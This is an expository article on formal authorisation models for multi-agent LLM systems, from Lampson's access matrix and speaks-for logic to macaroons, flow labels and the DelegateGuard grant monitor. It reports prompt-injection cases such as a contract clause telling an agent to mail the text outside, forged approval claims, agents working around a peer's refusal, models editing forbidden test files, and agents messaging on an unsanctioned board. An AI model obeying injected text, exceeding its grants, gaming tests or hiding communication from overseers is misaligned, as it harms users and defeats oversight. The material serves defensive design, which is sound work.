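# Capability-bounded trust calculi for authorisation between LLM agents

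## How agents pass work to one another, and what authorising them means

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as calling a tool or sending a message. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that such a program keeps state between turns, makes plans, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. When one agent hands part of a job to another, it also gives that agent some power to act. A capability-bounded trust calculus is a formal model of how much power is passed on, by which route and with whose approval. Its purpose is to stop the wording of a message from increasing that power. The phrase describes a family of models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, and no single established system has that name. The models borrow heavily from access control, the branch of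 computer security that determines who may do what to which resource.

### From the user's task to the worker

For example, a user might ask a firm's assistant for a one-page summary of a confidential contract, laid out in the house style. The request goes to the orchestrator, the agent that receives the user's task and hands parts of it to other agents. The orchestrator calls a tool that fetches the contract and puts the full text in its context, the material that the model reads before it chooses its next action. One clause in the contract is worded as a request to send the full text to an address outside the firm. The orchestrator writes the summary and sends it, with instructions, to a worker, an agent with a narrower job (formatting, in this case). The worker may call tools of its own and may read or write notes in a memory that several agents share. It returns the finished page with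 a report on how the work went, and the orchestrator reads both before deciding what to do next.

Systems differ in how they choose which agent acts next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a round-robin design, in which agents take turns in an order fixed at the start, and a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central orchestrator picks the next agent at every step. Some orchestrators also keep a ledger of the task outside the model. In all of these designs, each agent sees part of the other agents' history.

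A channel is any route by which content reaches an agent. In the contract job, the obvious channels are the user's instruction, a peer's message, a tool's result and the shared memory. Designers do not always know about every channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

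Triedman and colleagues also distinguish data from metadata on these channels. Data is the substance of an agent's answer. Metadata is everything that describes how the work is going, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator reads metadata and adapts to it, so if a worker reports that a file would not open, the orchestrator tries something else. A false status report that originated in a hostile document steers the orchestrator in the same way.

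### What a handoff contains

Part of a handoff happens outside the message, when the framework attaches tools to the worker and runs it under some session or credential. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and to other agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness also shows the orchestrator an identity for each subagent, and that choosing a subagent determines which permissions it receives.

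The message is a string. Suppose the orchestrator tells the worker to use the house style, mentions that the legal department has approved a copy for the other party, and then gives the summary with a clause quoted in full. The model reads the instruction, the claim of approval and the data as one run of text. A framework can add markers to show where the orchestrator's words stop and the contract's begin, but if the markers are plain text, whoever drafted the contract could have typed them too. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

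Claims of approval deserve more suspicion than they usually get. *PCM* (2026), which specifies a protocol for messages that carry proof of their claims, gives an example. An agent picks the identifiers of its own tool calls, so it can name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve the read, and then report that Alice approved refund-81-approved. The approval record matches this report, and an early draft of the protocol accepted the claim as proven. Even a correctly linked approval may cover a different request, as when Alice approved a refund of $5 and the message asks for $50.

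The problem can also start earlier, in the request the approver reads. In an example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent described an email to the user's boss but left out a blind copy to a second address. All fifteen language models acting as approvers said yes. When a gateway outside the agent wrote the request from the call's actual arguments, showing both recipients, all fifteen said no. This is one pair of requests tested on models, so we cannot infer from it how often people would be fooled. But a careful person could not have caught the second recipient either, because the agent's request omitted it.

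### Permission, authority and capability

A principal is a person, agent or service to which a system attributes permissions and statements. A permission is a single operation that a policy allows a principal to perform directly. For example, the worker has permission to read the summary, and the orchestrator has permission to send mail. A principal's authority covers all the effects it can bring about, directly or through others. An auditor who checks only permissions would therefore miss that a worker with no mail tool may still have the authority to send mail. The worker can write in its status report that the page has to go to the address in the contract, and the orchestrator may then send it.

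In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) define authority by what a principal *may* access and produce. This differs slightly from what it *can* bring about, and most of the problems arise from that difference. They define a grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval as an explicit confirmation by the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. The sequence of grants from the user to the agent that finally acts is a delegation chain.

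Authorising an agent, on this account, requires several decisions. The agent needs access to the source to read the contract, permission to disclose it to a hosted formatting service, and permission to share a draft with another agent. Delivery has its own conditions on content and recipient. Permission for one step does not carry over to the next. Zhou and Zhang also insist that information can properly influence a decision without granting any authority. For example, an agent may use a company directory to find the legal department's address, but the listing does not authorise it to send the contract there.

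In security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. ("Ability" is a safer word for what a model can do.) *Agent libOS* (2026) summarises the classical idea as binding designation to authority, meaning that the reference that identifies an object also entitles its holder to use it. Holders can pass on narrower versions of a capability, which is called attenuation. For example, an orchestrator could give a worker a token that only allows it to read one particular summary.

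Ambient authority is power that an agent can use merely because of its identity or session, without presenting a specific capability. If the orchestrator runs inside a logged-in mailbox, then whenever a sentence persuades the model to send a message, the orchestrator acts with full access to the mailbox. This makes the orchestrator a potential confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that a party without authority tricks into using the program's own authority.

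The contract job can fail in three ways. Confidential text can leak to the outside address. Authority can widen, so that the worker, or the person who drafted the clause, gains a power that nobody granted, such as the use of the orchestrator's mailbox. And the worker, which already has its instructions, can carry on after the user cancels the job.

These failures are independent. A worker authorised to use a hosted formatting service can leak the contract to that service without widening anyone's authority. An orchestrator can widen authority without leaking anything by giving the worker a mail tool it never uses. In the cancellation case, every permission may have been valid when the user gave it. Checking the call that started the work does not catch the cases Zhou and Zhang mention: a delegate that continues after its parent has changed the plan, a cached result that survives the loss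 of access to its source, and a retry that repeats an operation whose outcome is unknown.

### Three meanings of "trust", and what makes a calculus

The word "trust" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because authors use it for three different things.

Security engineers call a component trusted when their argument for the system's safety assumes that the component works correctly, so a fault in it would break the argument. The threat model in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) treats the agent's runtime and tools as trusted in this sense, but not the language model.

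*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) combines dimensions such as epistemic reliability and behavioural alignment into a single trust score, which governs what an agent may do. The design is motivated by the "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox" described in earlier work, in which higher trust between agents improves task success but also increases over-exposure of information and drift in authorisation.

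Trust can also mean letting one principal's words count as another's. If the user declares that the orchestrator speaks for her on layout, its instruction to use the house style counts as hers, but its instruction about recipients does not.

These meanings are easy to confuse. A worker with a score of 0.95 still needs authorisation to speak for the user, and an orchestrator that has valid authorisation may still be wrong about the contract.

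A calculus for authorisation is a set of rules for deriving statements about authority from other statements. For example, one rule might be that if the orchestrator may read the summary and passes that right to the worker with limits no wider than its own, the worker may read the summary within those limits. The worker may also *send* the summary if and only if that permission can be derived from the user's grants using the rules. The clause in the contract cannot contribute to the derivation, because no rule accepts contract text as a premise.

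In the strict sense, a calculus needs a fixed notation, explicit rules of inference and preferably theorems about what the rules can never derive. Some authors use the word more loosely, for a list of properties that a running system checks or for a scoring formula with a threshold. The looser usage is harmless as long as readers check what the paper proves. Even a strict calculus offers no protection unless a component outside the model, which security engineers call a reference monitor, checks every protected action against the rules before the action takes effect.

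### How far agents defer to their peers

Evidence from 2025 suggests that training does not reliably make models refuse improper requests from other agents, so it is unlikely to make much of this unnecessary. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models that were current in July of that year, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus (both May 2025 versions), Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) and several open-weight models. Each model received the same harmful request in three ways. Seventeen models carried it out when it came in the prompt, fifteen when it was hidden in a retrieved document, and all eighteen when it came from a peer agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 did not carry out the request when it was in the document, but did when it came from the peer.

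Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if even one run succeeded out of as many as eighteen, so the 100% figure is not a rate of obedience. The receiving agent's sole job in their set-up was to execute what the calling agent told it, which comes close to building in the deference. The contrast within the three models that refused one source and obeyed another holds despite these caveats.

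In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues tested whole systems built with the frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Hostile web content that imitated the system's own metadata led to unsafe code execution in an average of 45% to 64% of runs across models, depending on the orchestrator. Earlier injection techniques almost never worked on the same systems. In several runs, one agent refused for safety reasons, but the others worked around the refusal and completed the task.

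All of those models are now old. The evidence on newer ones is mixed, and neither of two studies from September 2026 repeats the earlier tests. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repairs that no honest fix could complete, and forbade them to edit the test file. None of the models edited it when told that a peer already had. A forged message claiming that someone in charge had authorised the edit sometimes worked. GPT-5.6 Sol made the edit in two of seven episodes when it had a full set of editing tools, and in none of seven when it had to construct an explicit patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the edit in one of five episodes under a less explicit instruction, then reversed it. Claude Fable 5.1 never made it. These findings do not overturn the 2025 result, because the samples are tiny and a peer's example is a weaker influence than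 a peer's request, but they suggest that false claims of approval are still a problem.

Mao and colleagues studied deference in the other direction, from orchestrator to worker. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks in which one of four subagents pursues a risky goal and the other three stay loyal to the user. They tested eight orchestrating models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, some under more than one harness, for a total of 16 systems. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average. Under the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6% of cases and Kimi K3 in 92.0%. These percentages cover only the runs in which a contradiction arrived. When orchestrators could choose how few subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence. A language model scored the responses,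 and its scores agreed reasonably but imperfectly with those of human experts.

Reversing the labels that showed which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response from 25.9% to 74.6%. Mao and colleagues tested the natural remedy, proving that the labels are genuine, with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The score for harm at the end of the task rose under all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 under OpenCode but by only 0.2 points under OpenClaw. The orchestrator apparently took proof of a subagent's identity as a reason to believe what it said, again confusing two meanings of trust.

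Timing also mattered. Even when the orchestrator had consulted all four subagents and had contradicting evidence, risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if it corrected course before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. This is a good reason to put the check before the action.

### What current frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three agent toolkits to see whether they check the actual values in a model's proposed tool call against a policy and block the call if the check fails. The toolkits were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments service.

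By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit lack per-call authorisation, a decision on whether a specific call with specific values may run. In LangChain, the model produces a tool name and a set of arguments, the dispatcher looks up the name, the code commonly validates the shape of the arguments, and the tool runs. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and the limits of a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount and customer. Mellafe Zuvic calls what these toolkits provide "capability gating", by which he means control over which tools the agent is offered, with no unforgeable token involved.

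In the contract example, if the worker has a mail tool, a shape check confirms only that the recipient field contains a string, so it accepts the outside address.

The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to *AgentCap* (2026), its authorisation rules cover server access and token validation, but do not standardise the intent behind a call or where the call's arguments came from.

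As a remedy, Mellafe Zuvic offers ScopeGate, a small program between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if the policy lists the tool, restricted arguments take permitted values, any sum of money is under its ceiling, and a call that needs protection against accidental repetition carries the right key. If an error occurs, it refuses the call. In his demonstration, a compromised model output would have redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default path carried out the change on a mock system, while ScopeGate refused it because the account was not on the verified list. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 hand-written attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an adaptive attacker.

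One author ran these tests on his own tool, as he more or less concedes. The audit covers defaults in public code, and a developer can add a human approval step or a policy check to any of the three toolkits. He did not examine Stripe's remote server. Still, anyone can verify the finding about defaults by reading the code, and the finding does not depend on how easily a given model is persuaded.

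ScopeGate would stop the contract from going to the outside address if the operator had listed the permitted recipients. It would not detect the confidential text in a message to a listed recipient, because it checks values and does not track where they came from. Its policy has to stay fixed for the whole conversation so that no model output can alter it, so if the user cancels halfway through, the gate would still allow whatever it allowed before.

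## Access matrices, capabilities, speaks-for logic and information-flow labels

A gate such as ScopeGate decides whether one call may run, but does not show what could follow if the orchestrator gave the worker one more right. Computer scientists began to model that kind of question in the 1960s and 1970s, for operating systems that many users shared. Each of their models depends on an assumption about the programs that hold the rights, and that assumption needs re-examining when the holder is a language model.

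### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) starts with processes that share nothing and communicate only by messages. The system puts the sender's name at the front of each message. If process 6389 sends 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The sender cannot alter the first number, so the receiver can use it to decide what to do for whom. Lampson found two faults in this arrangement. Nobody can stop a runaway process, and processes need elaborate private conventions before they can share anything. The cancelled contract job is an example of the first fault, because the worker already has its message and carries on.

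His remedy is a matrix. Each row belongs to a domain, meaning a protection context such as a user or a process. Each column belongs to an object, and each cell lists what the domain may do with the object. For the contract job, part of the matrix might look like this:

| | Contract | Summary | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | owner, read | read | owner, send |
| Orchestrator | read | owner, read, write | send* |
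| Worker | | read, write | |

The asterisk is Lampson's copy flag. A domain may copy a flagged right into another row, and it chooses whether the copy keeps the flag. A domain that owns an object may add any right anywhere in that object's column. A domain with "control" over another may delete rights from the other's row. Here the orchestrator can give the worker the right to send mail but not to read the contract.

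The matrix is mostly empty, so systems store it by column or by row. A column is kept with its object as an access control list, which records who may use the mailbox and how. A row is kept with its domain as a list of capabilities, which records everything the worker may use. Rows and columns hold the same facts, but with an access control list the system looks up who is asking, while with capabilities the asker has to present the right. Relationship-based access control, which derives permissions from relationships such as ownership, is another approach, and *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) extends it to agents.

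Suppose the orchestrator follows the clause in the contract and mails the full text to the outside address. The orchestrator has "read" in one column and "send" in another, so the matrix allows both steps. No cell records a right to send a particular document to a particular person. Lampson leaves the choice of objects to the designer, so an operator could make every recipient a separate object and grant "send" only for the legal department. That would block mail to the outside address but, like ScopeGate's list of recipients, it would not keep the full contract from a colleague in the legal department who should see only the summary.

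Lampson also noticed that his rules let an independent domain add rights to a subordinate's row, which a student program could use to cheat on a test. He suggested also requiring a right called "augment" over the row that receives the new rights. Without that requirement, any agent that owns an object could share it with the worker without the orchestrator's knowledge.

### Predicting where a right can go

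Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made the matrix precise enough to prove theorems about. Their protection system has finite sets of rights and commands. A command tests that certain rights are present in certain cells and then runs a fixed sequence of primitive operations, which enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, one command checks that a process owns a file and then enters "read" into another process's cell for that file. A command *leaks* a right if it enters the right into a cell that lacked it. A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands from that matrix leaks the right.

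Sharing a right counts as a leak under this definition, so every useful system leaks. Harrison and colleagues therefore say that before granting a right, a user should remove the "reliable" subjects from the matrix, which are herself and any others that could pass the right on but that she trusts not to. The system is then safe if the right cannot spread without the help of those subjects.

No algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. The proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside the matrix. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject that owns the next one. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and the machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the cell under the tape head. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and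 enters the new ones. When the tape runs out, a command creates a new subject. The right for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine will. Harrison and colleagues also simulate a universal machine, which gives a single protection system for which no algorithm can decide which starting matrices are safe.

As Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained*, this theorem shows that one can (all too easily) design rules that make safety undecidable. They complain that people take it to mean that safety is never decidable, and they count at least three protection systems in which it is. Harrison and colleagues themselves gave a decision procedure for systems in which each command performs a single primitive operation, though they admit that such systems are unrealistic, since one command could not both create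 a file and make its creator the owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in the complexity proof for this case. Safety is also decidable when the number of objects is limited, but even with no creation at all the problem is PSPACE-complete, so deciding it probably takes exponential time.

The advice to delete reliable subjects is hard to apply to agents. If the operator leaves the orchestrator in the matrix, the analysis immediately returns "unsafe", because one command lets the orchestrator pass the mail right to the worker. If she deletes it, she assumes that no text will ever cause it to pass on that right, and the injection results of 2025 are strong evidence against that assumption.

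Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, studies one fixed set of rules for changing who holds which rights. The protection state is a graph, and an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. If x has "take" over y, it can copy any right that y holds. If x has "grant" over y, it can give y any right that x itself holds. Subjects can also create new vertices and remove rights from their own arrows. When every vertex is a subject, p can acquire a given right over q if and only if some subject already holds that right and a path of take and grant arrows connects p to the holder. An algorithm can test this condition in time proportional to the size of the graph.

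The arrows in the path can point either way. Suppose the worker may use a printer that the orchestrator may not. The only arrow between them is the orchestrator's "grant" over the worker. The orchestrator creates a new object, with "take" and "grant" over it, and gives the worker "grant" over the object. The worker then grants the object its right to use the printer, and the orchestrator takes that right from the object. So if both cooperate, rights can pass from the worker to the orchestrator even when delegation runs only the other way.

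Snyder also defines theft, in which p acquires the right although no original holder grants it. A subject that lacks a right can steal it if and only if it can obtain "take" over some holder. Being able to read a shared memory where agents leave credentials is close to having "take" over each of those agents. But the definition assumes that holders never grant the right itself, and a language model can be persuaded to do so. The sharing test, which assumes full cooperation, is therefore safer for agents. Snyder's measure of conspiracy is the smallest number of subjects that must act before the right arrives, and he shows how to calculate it exactly. For agents, this is the number that an attacker has to persuade. In the contract job the number is one, because the worker obtains the mail right if the orchestrator alone makes one grant.

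All of this tracks rights, but the contract can leak without any transfer of rights. In an example from Miller and Shapiro, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but he has authority to read it as long as Alice sends him copies. An analyst can bound such authority from the arrangement of permissions alone, by assuming that every program does the worst it can. Knowing how some of the programs behave gives a tighter bound. ScopeGate's code can support one because it is short and fixed, but hoping that the orchestrator will use good judgement does not justify tightening the bound.

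The same point explains why *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) does not penalise a specification for lacking a "do not delegate further" rule. An agent bound by such a rule can still forward requests on someone else's behalf or share its key, so the rule hides delegation rather than preventing it.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, stored in a directory called SYSX, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on language feature use and wrote them to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, Hardy and his colleagues gave the compiler a "home files license" to write files in its own directory. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that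 name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it overwrite BILL, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some users may have legitimate access to files there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse BILL, but then someone would have to edit the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when the compiler received its licence. Meanwhile, the system's rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

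He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources: the user who ran it, and Tymshare, through the licence. It was supposed to use the user's authority to write debugging output and Tymshare's to write statistics, but it could not specify which authority to use for which file. Tymshare added a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler open a file on the user's authority alone, so that a request for BILL would fail. Soon some applications needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

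In a capability system, the compiler starts with a capability for STAT, and the user passes it another for the output file. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second, and it never handles a file name. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for that file and so can't pass one to the compiler.

Dennis and Van Horn described capability lists in 1966. Each process has a list, and each entry names an object and the kinds of access allowed. In Miller and Shapiro's version, a program can gain a capability by creating the object or by receiving the capability in a message from a program that already holds it.

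They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two strings. It has to look the names up for itself, so it needs power over every file that the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes two open connections, which are all that the program needs. (On ordinary Unix, `cat` runs with the user's full authority anyway, but it could do this job without it.)

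### When the designation is a phrase

Most agent systems work like `cp`, which takes file names as text and opens the files with the user's authority. When the user asks the orchestrator to send the page to legal, the model writes an address into the recipient field, and the mail tool sends the message using the logged-in session. Because the address is supplied separately from the authority to send, the clause in the contract can supply an address of its own, just as the user who learned the name BILL could supply that file name.

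Text can designate a resource, but no wording can make the text itself grant permission to use it. In Miller and Shapiro's model, anyone who can work out a piece of data can have it, whether it is the number 3 or a private key. Addresses and sentences that claim approval are both data. A password pasted into a prompt works for everyone who reads it, so it is only an apparent exception. Zagidulin and Caballero warn that tokens which work for any bearer tend to end up in logs and in agents' context, and they want a more deterministic component outside the agent to hold the keys.

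Dennis and Van Horn's numbered list of capabilities can work here. When the user picks a recipient, the harness looks the person up and adds a capability to the orchestrator's list that allows mail only to that person. If this is entry 3, the model writes "send to entry 3". The model can select entries but cannot add them, so it cannot send mail to the outside address. This is harder when the task is open-ended. If the user says "write to whoever drafted clause 9", some component has to turn a name found in the contract into a capability, and that component can itself become a confused deputy.

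A model with a short list of capabilities can still misuse them. In Hardy's compiler, one line of code writes statistics and another writes debugging output, so each capability has a fixed purpose. A language model has no code that fixes these purposes, so anything in its context can affect which capability it uses and what it sends.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that this problem exists even for ordinary programs. They call a program free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location an attacker cares about, the attacker either cannot affect the final value or could have written that value directly. Capabilities stop attacks like the one on BILL, in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write, but not attacks in which the deputy already holds the right capability and the attacker influences what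 it writes. In one example, a privileged program copies a value from a location the attacker controls into one the attacker cannot access. In another, the attacker's input only decides whether the program writes 41 or 42. Capabilities prevent every attack only if privileged code never holds a sensitive reference, and Rajani and colleagues concede that this rules out almost all practical programs.

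The contract job has the same flaw. Even if the orchestrator can mail only the legal department, the clause can still cause it to change a figure in the summary. Rajani and colleagues instead label each value with the least trusted principal that influenced it, and block values with low labels from being written to sensitive locations. This stops all the attacks they define, provided the labels also track influence through branches.

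It would also stop the summary, since any summary depends on the contract. For such cases they allow endorsement. In the compiler example, the bill should depend on the user's program, so the deputy endorses that influence. The compiler calculates the bill with a fixed function, which limits how a user can affect it, but nothing comparable limits how the contract can influence a summary written by a language model.

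### Who said it, and for whom

In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993) ask how a principal comes to believe that another is making a request, on its own behalf or someone else's. Their logic has two basic forms. "A says s" attributes the statement s to the principal A, and "A speaks for B" means that whatever A says counts as said by B. Speaking for is transitive, and a principal is committed to the consequences of what it says: if A says s, and A says that s implies t, then A says t.

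Delegation uses the handoff rule: if B says that A speaks for B, then A speaks for B. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) also treats a communication channel as a principal, so the logic can treat a message that arrives over a channel as something said by that channel.

In the contract job, suppose the worker has read the clause quoted in its instructions, and the mail gate obeys the user.

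1. The user says that the orchestrator speaks for the user.
2. The orchestrator says that the worker speaks for the orchestrator.
3. The worker says "send the contract to the outside address".
4. By handoff from line 1, the orchestrator speaks for the user.
5. By handoff from line 2, the worker speaks for the orchestrator.
6. From lines 4 and 5, the worker speaks for the user.
7. From lines 3 and 6, the user says "send the contract to the outside address".

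Every step is valid, yet the contract still leaves the firm. The orchestrator's delegation was meant only for help with layout, but unrestricted "speaks for" cannot record that limit, so any delegation covers every subject.

Quoting is more cautious. "The worker quoting the orchestrator says s" means only that the worker says that the orchestrator says s. The orchestrator may not have said s. The mail gate can treat "the worker quoting the orchestrator" as a separate principal with fewer permissions than the orchestrator.

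In 2000, Howell and Kotz restricted the speaks-for relation itself by giving a formal meaning to "A speaks for B regarding T", where T is a set of statements. A's statements count as B's only if they are in T. Suppose the user lets the orchestrator speak for her about layout and mail to the legal department, and the orchestrator lets the worker speak for it about layout. The worker's statements then count as the user's only if they are in both sets, so line 7 no longer follows.

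"Says" is harder to interpret when the speaker is a language model. The logic attributes to the orchestrator every statement that arrives on the orchestrator's channel, even one the model has only copied from the contract. It also attributes to the orchestrator whatever follows from those statements. If the orchestrator writes that anyone approved by legal may have a copy, and later writes that legal has approved the other party, the logic derives that the orchestrator says the other party may have a copy, even though the model may never have connected the two statements. Restricting speaks-for to statements in T helps only if a program can check whether a statement belongs to T. "Matters of layout" fails this test, because something would have to judge whether "add the recipient to the footer and send" is a matter of layout. If another model makes that judgement, the attacker can try to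 persuade that model too.

### Credentials that only get narrower

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are credentials that carry their own restrictions. A service keeps a secret key k and issues a token with an identifier and a signature, s₀ = H(k, identifier), where H is a keyed hash, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To restrict the token, the holder appends a condition, called a caveat, and replaces the signature with s₁ = H(s₀, caveat₁). A second caveat gives s₂ = H(s₁, caveat₂), and further caveats extend the chain in the same way. When someone presents the token, the service recomputes the chain from k, compares the last signature, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat. Removing the last caveat would require the previous signature, which is infeasible to recover from the current one.

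The orchestrator could append the caveats "read only", "this summary only" and "before 15:00" to its token for the document store and pass the result to the worker without contacting the store. A caveat can also require proof from a third party. If releasing a copy needs approval from the legal department, the caveat can require a matching token from that department's approval service, and text claiming approval will not satisfy it.

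An orchestrator cannot be persuaded to widen a token, because the cryptography does not depend on the holder's judgement. But it can still leave out a necessary caveat, or pass on its own wider token if both are in its context, since a basic macaroon works for whoever bears it. A caveat is also useful only if the service can check it. The store can check a time or a document number, but not whether a request is "for formatting purposes only".

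### Labels that follow the data

Denning's 1976 lattice of labels restricts who may receive a document's contents after an agent has read it, which the mechanisms described so far do not. Each piece of data and each destination has a security class, and the classes are ordered by where information may flow. Any two classes have a least upper bound, or join, which is the lowest class at least as restrictive as both. Data may move from x to y only if the class of x is at or below the class of y, and a result computed from several inputs takes the join of their classes.

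If the contract is confidential and the house style is public, the finished page is confidential. The outside address is classed as public, so neither the contract nor the page may be sent there, whoever asks. The worker can use a hosted formatting service only if the service is cleared for confidential material. The access matrix had no cell for this pairing of content and recipient. The same construction works for integrity with the order reversed, so a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input.

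An analyst can trace which outputs of an ordinary program depend on a secret by following each assignment and branch. In a language model, however, any part of the output may depend on anything in the context, so the only safe label is the join of the labels on everything the model has read. Once the orchestrator has opened the confidential contract, even its question about which typeface to use must be labelled confidential. A long-running agent accumulates restrictions until it can send messages to hardly anyone, and somebody then has to decide which restrictions to lift.

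*Agent libOS* pairs labels with capabilities. An operation needs a capability, and it must also stay within the task's limits and budget and satisfy any policy or human approval. Sending data requires a separate decision. The runtime, not the model, determines the data's sources and labels, identifies the sink, and checks that the sink has clearance. Where policy permits an exception, a person can issue a one-time release tied to that payload and sink. The data must also meet the operation's minimum integrity level, and a release cannot raise the data's integrity. Messages between agents keep their labels, so the orchestrator cannot remove the contract's labels by passing it through a worker. *Agent libOS* does not claim to stop a cleared recipient from forwarding what it receives. Proving noninterference, a stronger property, requires a formal account of the program that runs the agents.

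### Delegations that carry labels

Delegation can change who may read a document even when the document's label stays the same. Suppose the contract's label lets the legal department read it, and someone manages to record that an outside lawyer acts for the department. The lawyer may now read the contract too.

The flow-limited authorisation model of Arden, Liu and Myers (2015) describes principals and labels in the same terms. Each principal has a confidentiality part, representing the power to read its secrets, and an integrity part, representing the power to influence what it trusts. Information may flow from one label to another if the second protects secrecy at least as strongly and requires no more integrity than the first provides. Each delegation also has a label, which records how far to trust it and who may learn of it. To prove that one principal acts for another, the system may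 use only delegations with enough integrity for the decision being made. Attackers can therefore neither influence an authorisation decision nor learn secret trust relationships from it, a property Arden and colleagues call robust authorisation.

In the contract job, the orchestrator's remark that legal has approved a copy for the other party works like a delegation. The orchestrator had read the contract first, so the remark has no more integrity than the contract's drafter, and it cannot justify a decision that needs the user's integrity. The model also covers leaks through the answers to access questions. If a worker asks whether the other party's lawyer may read the contract, a "yes" reveals that the two firms are negotiating, so the worker needs clearance to receive the answer.

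The guarantee holds only if each delegation's label reflects everything that influenced it, which for a language model again means everything in its context. Once the orchestrator has read the contract, it can no longer delegate with the user's integrity, even for a harmless formatting job. It would have to issue the worker's grant before opening the contract, or get the user or a fixed program to endorse the grant afterwards.

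## DelegateGuard: grants that can only shrink as they are passed on

An orchestrator that has read a hostile contract can still delegate fairly safely if it can pass on only part of a grant written before the job began. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026) builds a reference monitor on this idea. A trusted adapter outside the model converts the user's authorisation into a root grant. Agents can split narrower grants off from it, and the monitor checks every action that moves data against the grants of the agent attempting it. The paper targets the three failures that threaten the contract job: leaks, widened authority and work that continues after cancellation.

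### The grant and the action test

A grant is a tuple of seven fields, g = (h, p, L, O, S, d, r). The holder h is the only agent that may use the grant. The purpose p is a hierarchical string, so "contract.summary.format" is narrower than "contract.summary". L is the set of data labels that the holder may move, O the set of operations and S the set of sinks, meaning destinations. The depth d limits how many further handoffs may follow, and the bit r records whether someone has revoked the grant. For the contract job, the adapter might write the first of these grants and the orchestrator might create the second:

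| Field | Orchestrator's grant | Worker's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder h | orchestrator | worker |
| Purpose p | contract.summary | contract.summary.format |
| Labels L | contract, house style, directory | contract, house style |
| Operations O | read, write, transmit | read, transmit |
| Sinks S | shared workspace, legal department, reply to user | shared workspace |
| Depth d | 1 | 0 |
| Revoked r | no | no |

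The worker needs the label "contract" even though it only sees the summary, because a summary of the contract inherits the contract's label.

Suppose agent x proposes to perform operation o on data with labels M, for purpose q, and deliver the data to sink s. The monitor allows this if x holds a grant with purpose p, labels L, operations O and sinks S such that q is the same as p or narrower, M ⊆ L, o ∈ O and s ∈ S, and neither the grant nor any of its ancestors has been revoked. These tests do not depend on the wording of any message. A single grant must pass them all, so an agent with two grants cannot combine the label from one with the sink from the other.

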